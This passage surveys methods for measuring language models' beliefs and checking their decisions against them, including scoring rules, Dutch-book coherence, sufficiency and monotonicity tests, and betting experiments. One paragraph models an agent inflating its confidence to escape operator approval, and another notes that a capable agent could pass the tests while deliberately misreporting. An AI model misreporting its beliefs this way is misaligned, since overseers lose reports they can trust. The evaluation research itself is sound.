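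With instructed decision thresholds, researchers try to remove this uncertainty by telling the model what is at stake. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models tables of past cases and asked for nine separate decisions about a new one. The stated stakes made acting worthwhile above a probability of 0.1 in the first decision, 0.2 in the second, and so on up to 0.9. If a model acts at every threshold up to 0.7 but declines at 0.8 and 0.9, its decisions imply a belief between 0.7 and 0.8.

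This only works if the model switches once between acting and declining. A model that acts at 0.3, declines at 0.4 and acts again at 0.5 doesn't reveal any single belief. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning switched once in every case. With reasoning off, it did so 82% to 90% of the time, depending on how many features the past cases had. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so 71% of the time on the simplest tables and 45% on the hardest. The method also assumes that the model can apply the rule. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities it had reported, it still failed to choose the matching action at least 10% of the time with reasoning off. A switch in the wrong place may therefore come from a mistake in applying the rule.

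### Repeated sampling and probes

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so testers often ask several times and average. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* asks five times per case in a context that contains nothing else. Yamin and colleagues also repeat their questions in fresh contexts, which lets them estimate how often the model would choose each action. Averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a model that consistently overstates its confidence. It can also combine different beliefs into one that no running agent holds, as the experiments on individual instances below illustrate.

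A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, so it doesn't rely on what the model writes. But most probes need labelled training examples, and Yamin and colleagues argue that these labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to interpret the output as the model's own belief. For instance, a probe trained on old failures labelled with their true causes might learn to diagnose failures from log details that are present in the activations but don't affect the model's decisions. The probe's probability of 0.9 for a database fault could then be a good estimate even if the agent was acting on a probability of 0.3. Probes also require access to the network's internals, which companies don't usually give to outside testers of closed models.

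### Proper scoring rules

Economists and statisticians have a well-developed answer to the problem of dishonest or careless forecasts, which is to pay for accuracy in the right way. A scoring rule turns a forecast and the actual outcome into a reward or penalty. It is strictly proper if a forecaster who wants the best expected score can get it only by reporting the probability they actually hold. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes $p$ and reports $r$ expects a penalty of

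$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the penalty is smallest when $r=p$. At $p=0.7$, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between report and outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so the forecaster would do better to exaggerate.

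The Brier score is closely connected to decision thresholds. Suppose a forecaster reports one probability, and someone uses it to decide whether to act at every threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. Acting when the event doesn't happen incurs a loss of $t$, and failing to act when it does incurs a loss of $1-t$. Adding up these losses over all thresholds gives half the Brier penalty. An exaggerated report causes wrong decisions at the thresholds between the true belief and the report, so exaggerating raises the forecaster's expected penalty. As Sun and colleagues note, a rational agent's reported belief should therefore match the belief that its threshold decisions reveal.

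All this assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) states the standard result for a risk-neutral agent, one that values every extra point equally. Experimenters pay human subjects money and assume that they want more of it. Yamin and colleagues say that a comparable assumption about a language model is hard to justify, and that it is hard to offer a model a credible incentive in a simulation. A prompt can promise points, but it is unclear what the model would gain from them.

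Other incentives can outweigh the score. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) gives a formula for how far a forecaster will inflate its reports when a proper scoring rule is combined with a reward for sounding confident. The repair agent might face both incentives if its operator lets more confident agents act without approval. Suppose the agent values that freedom at 0.2 times its report, on the same scale as the Brier penalty. It will then minimise $(r-p)^2-0.2r$ by reporting 0.1 more than it believes. An agent that believes 0.7 will report 0.8, the point at which the diagnostic stops being worthwhile.

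Yamin and colleagues tested whether merely mentioning a proper score in a prompt changes a model's answers. They asked four model configurations for the probability of a medical diagnosis, with and without saying that the answer would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 at two reasoning settings and for DeepSeek R1, the answers changed about as much as they did when the same prompt was repeated. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed considerably more. The first three may have been stable because they were already reporting their beliefs, but we would equally expect this if the promised score had no effect on them.

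During training, the incentive is real because the reward changes the network. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correct answers with a Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence, and proves that the expected reward is highest when that confidence equals the chance of being correct. Such training should produce better calibrated reports, but the model may not use the same confidences to make decisions. Sun and colleagues found that rewarding accurate beliefs didn't necessarily lead to better choices. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that we usually want honest answers from a model in ordinary use, when no reward depends on them.

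### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

Each measurement method is imperfect, so one option is to use many and see whether they agree. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether a single hidden number can account for a model's answers to many different prompts about the same case. If it can, they argue, it is useful to describe the model as having a belief.

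They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- patients who might have chronic kidney disease, from a US health survey
- games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf
- social science experiments, where the model predicts which of two conditions will produce the higher average result.

Nine models each gave 16 answers about every case, in response to separate prompts. Three answers were reports of likelihood: a numerical probability, a choice among five probability ranges, and a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 presented four levels of risk in three equivalent ways. For example, a model could be asked whether to screen a patient if the threshold for screening is a 20% probability of disease, whether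 to screen if missing a case is four times as bad as a needless screening, or whether to accept a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. It should answer yes to all three if it believes the probability of disease is at least 20%.

Smolin and Wilder write $z$ for the hidden degree of belief in a case. They assume that once $z$ is fixed, the 16 outputs are independent, so any connection between a model's answers has to run through $z$. The numerical report varies randomly around an average of $z$. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the chance of a "yes" follows

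$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{yes}_j)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(z)=\ln\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

The slope $\beta_j$ is positive, so a stronger belief makes a "yes" more likely. A large $\beta_j$ means a sharp switch from "no" to "yes", and $\alpha_j$ determines where the switch happens. Answers on the five-point scales follow a similar formula with several cut-off points.

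To see what the slope does, suppose a repair agent switches from testing to repairing at once at $z = 0.8$. With a slope of 2, it repairs at once about 25% of the time when $z$ is 0.7 and 67% of the time when $z$ is 0.85. With a slope of 10, these figures are about 0.5% and 97%. The agent with a slope of 2 responds to its belief, but so loosely that a tester who knew the belief would often mispredict its choice.

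Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on one set of cases and tested them on others. In the test cases, they inferred $z$ from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Scores for weaker models were much lower, roughly in line with the models' positions on a general capability index.

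A flexible enough formula could fit almost any set of answers, so a better test is whether the formulas predict decisions they weren't fitted to. Smolin and Wilder fitted them to two of the three ways of presenting risk and predicted decisions in the third, then did the same with the three domains. For the best language models, predictions stayed accurate even when both the presentation and the domain were new. For weaker models, they became significantly less accurate. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. This is fairly good evidence that the strong models' answers share one underlying quantity that behaves like a degree of belief.

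A tester would rather not ask 16 questions before every action. For the best models, inferring $z$ from the numerical report alone preserved over 90% of the predictive performance above chance. For example, if all the other outputs gave a concordance of 0.90 and the report alone gave 0.87, the share preserved would be (0.87 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50), or about 93%. The report was a much poorer substitute in weak models.

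This result supports simply asking capable models for a number, but it concerns how the numbers rank the cases more than how large they are. An agent that reported 0.35 whenever it acted on 0.7 could still rank every case correctly, but a tester who put 0.35 into the regret formula would get the wrong answer. Smolin and Wilder's method can't correct this error because it uses the report to define the scale of $z$. The error would instead appear as a misplaced decision threshold.

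Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models switched from "no" to "yes" at values of $z$ well away from the instructed ones, and at different values depending on the presentation. These models often required a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision under a stated threshold. A consistent error in the report would have moved the thresholds in all three presentations by the same amount, so it can't explain the differences between them. Caution about bets might explain them, and Smolin and Wilder leave open whether such caution is irrational. They conclude that weaker models may have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds they plot, came closest to the instructed thresholds and showed little framing effect.

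A sceptic could accept these results and still deny that the models believe anything. In a blog post, Wilder agrees that predictability isn't enough, since many systems are predictable without having beliefs. He thinks it becomes useful to attribute beliefs to a system when its behaviour follows from them roughly as a rational agent's would. The more practical limitation for testing plans is that every decision in the study was a single choice about one yes-or-no question, whereas an agent repairing a service has to act on several uncertain facts over many steps.

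### The model's belief and the instance's belief

Smolin and Wilder also looked at where a belief comes from within a single run. A model randomly samples the reasoning it writes before answering, so that reasoning varies between runs. Two instances can therefore start from the same evidence and end up with different reasoning in their context windows.

For this experiment Smolin and Wilder used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, with 30 cases from each domain. For each case, the model wrote five pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, without being asked for a number. They then had the model continue from each piece five times, asking for a numerical probability. This gave 25 reports per case and 750 for each model in each domain. About half of the variation among reports on the same case came from which piece of reasoning the model continued from, and the other half from differences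 among answers that continued from the same piece.

The reasoning affected decisions as well. In a second experiment, they sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked for all 16 outputs after each one. Reports and decisions usually predicted each other better when both followed the same piece of reasoning, but predictions across different pieces still beat chance. So the instances of a model have much in common, as we would expect from their shared training, but their reasoning can lead them to different beliefs. The figure of one half is a share of the variation and doesn't measure how large the variation was, so the source of the differences would not matter if an agent's reports all fell between 0.69 and 0.71.

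When the differences are large, a tester has to decide whose belief to measure. Wilder lists as candidates the base model, the model with a particular system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the model with an entire conversation. Wilder also considers personas that a model can adopt. For a test of plan rationality, the relevant belief is the instance's, because the instance produced the plan.

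Averaging beliefs over instances can make some instances appear to have regret when they have none. Suppose half the instances of a repair agent conclude that the probability of a configuration fault is 0.85, and the other half conclude that it is 0.55. The first group repairs at once and the second group runs the diagnostic, so every instance chooses the best action given its own belief. A tester who asks for the probability in fresh contexts will get an average of 0.7. If regret is calculated from that average, the instances that repaired at once have a regret of 10, and half the runs look irrational.

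A better procedure is to copy the agent's context window just before it acts, ask the copy for its probability, and let the original continue without seeing the question. This keeps the reasoning that led to the decision and avoids influencing the action. However, the copy and the original may each write further reasoning and reach different beliefs. Questioning several copies would show how much their answers vary. If they all report probabilities between 0.6 and 0.75, the tester can be reasonably confident that the diagnostic was worth running.

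### Dutch books

A plan usually depends on beliefs about several events, and these must be coherent together as well as individually. An early study, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about pairs of events, such as rain and cold weather. It combined the answers into sums that must equal zero for any coherent forecaster. Many of the sums did not, and the errors resembled those that people make. The sums were closer to zero for models with more parameters.

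Testing a few chosen sums can miss other inconsistencies. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) suggests a more complete test, based on a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. It treats each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets at these prices that makes a profit for the bettor whatever happens. De Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists exactly when a single probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities. Answers that permit no Dutch book would therefore pass any other test of coherence.

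Suppose the repair agent states a probability of 0.85 for a configuration fault and 0.30 for a database fault, although exactly one of them is present. A bettor sells the agent half a ticket on each fault, for 0.425 and 0.15, a total of 0.575. One of the half-tickets will pay out 0.5, so the bettor makes 0.075 whichever fault it is. The bettor has staked one unit in total, so the guaranteed profit is 0.075 per unit staked.

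No other bets of the same size can guarantee more than 0.075. The coherent probabilities 0.775 and 0.225 are each 0.075 away from what the agent said. If these were the true chances, a bettor would gain at most 0.075 on average for each unit staked, and a guaranteed profit can't be larger than the average profit.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this maximum as a measure of incoherence. For stated probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ it is

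$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\ \min_{\omega}\ \sum_i b_i\,\bigl(x_i(\omega)-p_i\bigr),$$

where $b_i$ is the stake on event $i$, with a negative value for a bet against it, and $x_i(\omega)$ is 1 if the event happens in outcome $\omega$ and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses the stakes to make the worst outcome as profitable as possible. Andrews and Sarkar show that this profit always equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, measured by the largest change to any one of them. A computer can find it with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under simple constraints. The calculation doesn't require knowing what eventually happened, so a tester can apply it before the agent makes any repair.

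### Coherence in fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on forecasts of stock returns. They picked 50 trading dates at random from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each date, making 100 "stock-days". The models were given a stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and asked for probabilities about the next day's return. The possible returns were divided into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, such as "above zero" or "not in the lowest range". Each model answered one question per session, with no access to its other answers.

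GPT-OSS-120B, the model studied most closely, was also the most coherent of the 15. Betting against it guaranteed an average profit of about 0.002 per unit staked, which is small but about 40 times what rounding to four decimal places could produce. In one of its worst cases, it gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in the range just below zero, 0.3833 to one in the range just above zero, and 0.8167 to a return in either range, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed an average guaranteed profit of 0.1994, about a hundred times as high. A repair agent would be about as incoherent as Mistral Small 3.2 if it gave 0.85 to the configuration and 0.55 to the database.

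Accuracy varied far less than coherence. Average Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157, perhaps because next-day returns are hard for any forecaster to predict. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but comparing the models only on accuracy would have missed the very large differences in coherence.

Incoherence increased when the questions had more logical connections. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks and added joint events, such as both returns falling in the lowest range, the guaranteed profit rose by an average of 0.0024, which is more than the entire average profit in the basic test. Adding questions cannot lower this measure, so they also compared question sets of equal size and found more incoherence where the events were more tightly linked. This is a concern for planning because a multi-step plan depends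 on how events combine.

Andrews and Sarkar also added irrelevant notes to the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a comment that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes significantly increased incoherence, and the worst raised it about tenfold. The largest effects came from a user's admittedly uninformed guess of 70% and from an expression of optimism. A forecaster might reasonably adjust its probabilities in response to the user's mood, but they should remain coherent. A working agent's context window is full of incidental text, so its beliefs may be less coherent than those measured with a clean test prompt.

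Random variation can't explain most of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions for 95% of questions, and averaging the repetitions helped only modestly. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence, so a tester who needs usable numbers should ask about related events together. But the model can then adjust its later figures to fit the earlier ones, so the result is weak evidence that it had coherent beliefs before the tester asked.

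These prompt experiments tested only one model, and only on forecasts of stock returns, so the numbers may not carry over to software repair. A model can also appear coherent because it gives most items probabilities near 0 or 1, which are easy to make add up. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint, found that this partly explained why a model with 7 billion parameters appeared almost perfectly coherent.

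The distinction between models and instances also matters when testing coherence. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role and testing coherence only within it, since answers in different roles needn't agree. Dragonevskiy gives the example of a model that learns from two writers with different styles who contradict each other. If it imitates them perfectly, it might give a claim a probability of 0.8 when the question resembles the first writer's style and 0.2 when it resembles the second's. A bettor could exploit the difference, but the two probabilities would come from separate instances, each giving a different writer's opinion. To show that one agent is incoherent, a tester should ask the related questions in copies of the same context window.

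### How incoherence affects a plan

The repair agent that states 0.85 for the configuration and 0.30 for the database has given figures that support different plans. The first supports repairing the configuration at once. The second implies a probability of 0.70 for the configuration, which supports running the diagnostic first. A tester could try to resolve the conflict by adjusting the two figures until they add up to 1, but there is more than one way to do that.

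| How the tester reads the two figures | Probability of a configuration fault | Value of repairing at once | Value of testing first | Regret of repairing at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the configuration figure | 0.85 | 85 | 80 | 0 |
| Subtract the database figure from 1 | 0.70 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| Lower both figures by the same amount | 0.775 | 77.5 | 80 | 2.5 |
| Divide both figures by their total | 0.739 | 73.9 | 80 | 6.1 |

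Three of the four readings favour the diagnostic, but counting readings doesn't settle the question, because the tester can't tell from the two figures which reading the agent would act on. The tester should either report that the regret of repairing at once lies between 0 and 10, or ask again with both faults in the same question.

The size of the guaranteed profit doesn't measure how much incoherence damages a plan. An agent that states 0.40 for the configuration and 0.75 for the database also loses 0.075 per unit staked. But the database is the likelier fault whether its probability is 0.75 or 0.60 (1 − 0.40), and the diagnostic is worth running at either probability. The first agent's incoherence matters because its figures fall on either side of 0.8, the threshold for running the diagnostic.

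Conditional plans also depend on what the agent expects to believe after each result. The repair agent should assign the configuration a probability of about 0.95 if the diagnostic points to it and about 0.21 if the diagnostic points to the database. Weighted by the chances of the two results, 0.66 and 0.34, these average to the original 0.70. Yamin and colleagues checked this kind of consistency in medical cases. They asked models for the probability of a condition, its probability given each possible value of another fact about the patient, and the chance of each value. The mismatches were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities.

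A mismatch of this kind can change the plan even when the agent's current probability is right. Suppose the repair agent states a probability of 0.70 that the configuration is at fault, and says this would become 0.95 after a configuration reading and 0.60 after a database reading. The average of the two conditional figures, weighted by the chance of each reading, is about 0.83 when it should be 0.70. Based on the 0.70 and the known reliability of the diagnostic, the agent should test before it repairs. Based on the conditional figures, it would repair the configuration after either reading, so running the diagnostic would waste 10.

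## Checking single choices against stated beliefs

Suppose the repair agent states a probability of 0.7 for a configuration fault, then repairs the configuration without running the diagnostic. Skipping the diagnostic is a mistake if it costs 10, but not if the agent puts the cost at 25 or really believes the probability is 0.85. A tester who sees only the stated belief and the choice can't tell whether the agent made a mistake, assigned the diagnostic a higher cost, or misstated its belief.

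Any one choice has this ambiguity because it depends on both belief and utility. A tester can try to remove the ambiguity by telling the agent the payoffs. Yamin and colleagues instead leave the utility unknown and look across many choices for patterns that no utility could explain. For each case, they record the evidence the model saw, the probability it stated, the action it took in a separate context window, and the true state of the world, which the model never learns. They then ask whether a roughly rational agent that really held the stated beliefs could have taken the same actions.

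### Roughly rational agents

Strict maximisation of expected utility would be too demanding a standard here, since a language model's choices vary from one attempt to the next and a single lapse would rule it out. Yamin and colleagues therefore use a wider class of agents called perturbed utility maximisers. An agent of this kind chooses a probability $q_a$ for each action $a$ so as to maximise

$$\sum_a q_a\,EU(a)-C(q),$$

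where $C$ is a penalty that makes some mixtures of actions more costly than others. In the best-known version, the logit model, $C$ favours even mixtures, so the agent sometimes takes the worse action, and does so more often when little is at stake. At a belief of 0.7, testing first is worth 80 to the repair agent and repairing at once is worth 70. If we measure utility in units of 10 points, a logit agent tests first about 73% of the time. At a belief of 0.5 the gap grows to 30 points, and the agent tests first about 95% of the time.

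Other penalties describe agents that stay close to a default policy, agents that guard against the worst of several possible utility functions, and agents for whom paying attention takes effort. Failing a test that allows for all of these is more serious than falling short of perfect rationality.

The utility in this formula may depend on the action and the true state, but not on the evidence the agent saw. Without that restriction, any behaviour would count as rational. Suppose an agent repairs the database whenever a timeout message appears in the log. We could assign it a utility of 1 for repairing the database after such a message and 0 for doing anything else then. It would be maximising its utility even if it had no belief about what caused the failure.

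The restriction has a drawback, because real preferences can depend on the evidence. For example, a doctor might be more willing to diagnose an illness in older patients because missing it would harm them more. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether a decision reflects a belief about the illness or a preference that happens to track it, so Yamin and colleagues choose to count anything in the agent's decisions that predicts the true state as part of its belief.

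### Sufficiency

A stated belief is sufficient if it contains all the information about the outcome that the agent's action reveals. In a perturbed utility maximiser, the evidence affects the action only through the belief. When the belief is the same, only chance makes the action vary, so knowing the action shouldn't help predict the outcome.

Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same probability of illness, 0.6. It diagnoses illness in 50 of them, and 40 of those (80%) are ill, compared with 20 (40%) of the other 50. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 100 patients are ill. But something in the evidence helped the model pick out the ill patients, and its stated probability didn't reflect it.

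Predicting 0.6 for every patient gives an average squared error of 0.24. Predicting 0.8 for the diagnosed patients and 0.4 for the others lowers the error to 0.20, a reduction of about 17%. This reduction measures how much the stated probabilities were missing. Recalibrating them wouldn't help, because any correction would still give all 100 patients the same number.

An honest agent can fail this test in at least two ways. In one, the model sincerely thinks that age has nothing to do with the illness and gives every patient a 0.6 probability of being ill, but it diagnoses the 50 older patients because it worries more about missing an illness in them. If older patients are in fact ill more often, the data could look exactly like those above. The restriction on utility excludes this kind of evidence-dependent preference.

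Random variation in the reports can also cause a failure. Separate instances may reach different beliefs about the same patient. Suppose a model usually gives a patient 0.8, but the instance asked for a probability reports 0.6. The instance that chooses the action will probably be nearer 0.8 and make the diagnosis. Its action then adds information even though neither instance misreported its belief. In the experiment described below, repeated reports about the same patient had a standard deviation of about 0.1, so this variation may explain part of the result. Averaging several reports per patient before running the test would reduce the problem.

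When sufficiency fails, regret computed from the stated belief can be wrong for the same reason as regret computed from an average over instances. If the repair agent always states 0.7 but believes 0.9 when it repairs immediately and 0.5 when it tests first, both choices are correct. But the regret computed from its stated belief is 10 for every immediate repair.

### Monotonicity

An agent whose reports and actions are both random meets the sufficiency condition, since neither contains any information. Yamin and colleagues therefore add monotonicity, which means that as the stated belief rises, choices should shift towards the actions that are worth more if the belief is true.

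With more than two actions, a tester can't check this one action at a time. A doctor who can clear a patient, defer the decision or diagnose an illness will defer most often when the stated probability of illness is in the middle of the range, so the share of deferrals rises and then falls. The tester can instead score each action by how much more it is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, $d_a=u(a,\text{ill})-u(a,\text{healthy})$. The average score of the actions taken should then rise with the stated probability. The invented figures below use scores of 0 for clearing, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing.

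| Stated probability of illness | Clear | Defer | Diagnose | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.1 |
| Middle | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.5 |
| High | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.9 |

This follows from the definition of the agent. Let $q$ be its mixture of actions at belief $p$ and $q'$ its mixture at a higher belief $p'$. Each mixture is at least as good as the other at its own belief:

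$$\sum_a q_a EU_p(a)-C(q)\ \ge\ \sum_a q'_a EU_p(a)-C(q'),$$
$$\sum_a q'_a EU_{p'}(a)-C(q')\ \ge\ \sum_a q_a EU_{p'}(a)-C(q).$$

If we add the two lines, the penalties cancel. Raising the belief from $p$ to $p'$ changes the expected utility of action $a$ by $(p'-p)\,d_a$, so what remains is

$$(p'-p)\Bigl(\sum_a q'_a d_a-\sum_a q_a d_a\Bigr)\ge 0.$$

The average score therefore can't fall as the belief rises, whatever form the agent's randomness takes.

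The tester still doesn't know the scores, because they come from the agent's utility. Yamin and colleagues sort the stated probabilities into five groups, from low to high, and use a computer to search for scores between 0 and 1 that make the average rise from each group to the next. Their statistic is the smallest rise under the most favourable scores. For the table above, it would be 0.4. A positive value means choices move strictly with beliefs, and a negative value means no set of scores fits.

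The search is easy to pass. A model that clears patients more often when it thinks they are more likely to be ill will pass, because the computer can give clearing a score of 1 and diagnosing a score of 0. Such a model behaves like a rational agent that wants ill patients to go untreated. A model that uses the same mixture of actions at every belief also meets the weak version of the condition, which only forbids a fall, so only a strict rise is evidence that actions change with the stated belief.

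Yamin and colleagues prove that sufficiency and weak monotonicity are together all that can be tested with this kind of data. If both hold, there is some utility function and some penalty $C$ for which an agent that truly held the stated beliefs would produce exactly the same pattern of reports, actions and outcomes. The proof uses the choices to construct a penalty that makes them optimal. If either condition fails, no such agent exists. To challenge a belief that has passed both tests, a tester therefore needs more information, such as knowledge of the agent's utility or access to the network's internals. Passing means only that the data don't refute the stated belief, and a capable agent could pass while deliberately misreporting.

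### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied these tests to four diagnostic tasks. Two used real data, from heart records labelled with structural heart disease and from a US telephone survey with questions about diabetes. The other two used probability models that a pediatrician had built for fever and infant crying. The researchers described each patient in ordinary language, for example by age group, sex and heart trace results. In one prompt, they asked for the probability of the condition. In another, they asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to, which gave three possible actions: diagnose, clear or defer. They did not mention payoffs in either prompt, so the models' utilities were unknown.

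The team tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, repeating each case five times. In a direct statistical test, actions contained information missing from the stated probabilities in all 16 combinations of model setting and task, though the amount varied widely. The table gives the percentage by which squared error fell when a statistical model predicted the condition from both the stated probability and the action, rather than from the stated probability alone.

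| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | about 30 |

A negative figure means that adding the action made the predictions slightly worse, which can happen when the action contributes mostly noise. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only eight of the 16 pairings. So the direct test detected missing information in all 16 pairings, but in half of them there was too little to improve predictions reliably.

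Poor calibration doesn't explain the failures. When Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the stated probabilities, all 16 pairings still failed the direct test, and the estimate of missing information went up in 15 of them. Their recalibration method can merge neighbouring probabilities, which may have discarded some of the information in the originals.

Monotonicity held strictly in nine pairings and weakly in six. The only failure was Llama 4 Scout on fever, where the statistic was −0.011. On crying, the same model had the largest value, 0.266, and the largest estimate of missing information. Its choices followed its stated probabilities closely, but it also used evidence not reflected in those probabilities.

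No model's choices rose strictly with its stated beliefs on the diabetes task, so the near-zero figures in that column need careful interpretation. A model that gave every patient the same answer would score exactly zero for missing information, because a constant action carries no information. Its stated beliefs would look sufficient even though they had guided none of its decisions.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models, but whether they are small enough depends on the decision. Suppose the repair agent always states a probability of 0.7, but believes 0.85 in the half of cases where it repairs at once and 0.55 in the half where it tests first. If those beliefs match the true frequencies, knowing its action would cut the squared error by about 11%, close to the figure for GPT-5 with high reasoning on heart disease. A discrepancy of this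 size matters for the repair decision, because the diagnostic is worth running at 0.55 but not at 0.85.

All the models in this experiment date from 2025, so the results may not describe current ones, especially since Smolin and Wilder later found that the missing information was typically small in capable models.

### Coherence is a separate matter

The same models also took the coherence test described earlier. Those that did well on sufficiency and monotonicity didn't always do well on coherence, and no model was consistently the most coherent.

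Coherence concerns how a model's stated probabilities relate to each other, while sufficiency and monotonicity relate one stated probability to one choice. If the repair agent that gives 0.85 to the configuration and 0.30 to the database always acts on the first figure, its choices can agree perfectly with that figure, and the second never affects them. Yamin and colleagues point out that their definition of a roughly rational agent doesn't require its beliefs to form a valid probability distribution. Conversely, a model might state perfectly coherent probabilities but choose its actions by some unrelated habit.

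A conditional plan depends on several probabilities, so testing such a plan requires checking that the agent's probabilities are coherent, even if the agent scores well on the choice tests.

### Betting against a market

Sufficiency and monotonicity allow for any utility, so they miss mistakes that would be obvious to someone who knew what the agent wanted. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (also circulated as *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) fixed the utility by telling each model which utility function to maximise. They tested seven models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and three smaller open models) on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's belief about each question both by asking for a number and by reading the probabilities it gave to a one-letter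 answer. Then they showed the model the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and required it to bet.

One question asked whether any of three leading AI companies would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, and the market put the probability at 0.454. Suppose a model believes 0.6. If its utility is linear in money, it should put all $100 on "yes", for an expected profit of about $32. Putting the $100 on "no" has an expected loss of about $27, so by the model's own belief the regret of that bet is about $59. With logarithmic utility, which makes large losses more painful, the best stake on "yes" is a fraction

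$$\frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

of the money, where $p$ is the belief and $m$ the market's probability. Here that is about $27.

The models' bets often contradicted their measured beliefs. Under every combination of utility and measurement method, each model bet on the side its belief favoured at most 79% of the time, and under many combinations the GPT models bet against their beliefs more than half the time. The bets were also poorly sized. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than a bet of zero would have been.

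To check whether the models could solve this kind of problem, Pal and colleagues offered them bets on a fair coin at skewed odds. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the optimal amount every time. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small always chose the right side but got some amounts wrong, and Gemma 2 chose the wrong side in two of four conditions. One worked example in the sample prompt wrongly gives the stake as $13.30 instead of the formula's $40, but this evidently didn't mislead the best models. At least for these models, an inability to work out a bet doesn't explain the results on real questions.

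### Could the models simply be cautious?

One objection is that turning down a favourable bet may show risk aversion. Suppose someone with $150 and logarithmic utility thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening. They should refuse a bet that wins $100 if the event happens and loses $100 if it doesn't, because the possible loss of two thirds of their money lowers their expected utility by more than the likelier gain raises it. Their refusal is therefore consistent with a belief of 0.6.

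The objection works well against tests that offer a bet of fixed size and record only whether the model accepts. It is much weaker against Pal and colleagues, whose models had to bet but could choose how much. A cautious model could have staked a dollar on the side it favoured. For an expected-utility maximiser with no other money riding on the event, that is always better than betting on the other side, however much it dislikes risk. Caution can't explain the badly sized bets either. A cautious bettor picks the right side and stakes too little, which is still closer to its best bet than staking nothing. To end up further away than staking nothing, a model has to pick the wrong side or stake more than twice the right amount.

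Some behaviour outside expected-utility theory could still produce bets on the wrong side. People tend to give small probabilities more weight than they should, and a model that did the same might buy a long shot priced at 5% even though it believes the chance is only 3%. Yamin and colleagues show that their sufficiency test avoids this problem. An agent with distorted attitudes to risk still acts only on its belief, so among patients it believes are equally likely to be ill, its choice shouldn't predict who is ill.

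A better defence of the models is that the belief behind a bet may have differed from the one Pal and colleagues measured. The betting prompt asked the model to form its own estimate and allowed it to reason, whereas the one-letter answers were given without reasoning. When a belief is close to the market's probability, a small change in it can reverse which side is the better bet. Each model's bets in the two utility conditions had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.9, so random variation between attempts can't be the main cause of the mismatch, but a consistent difference between beliefs formed with and without reasoning could be.

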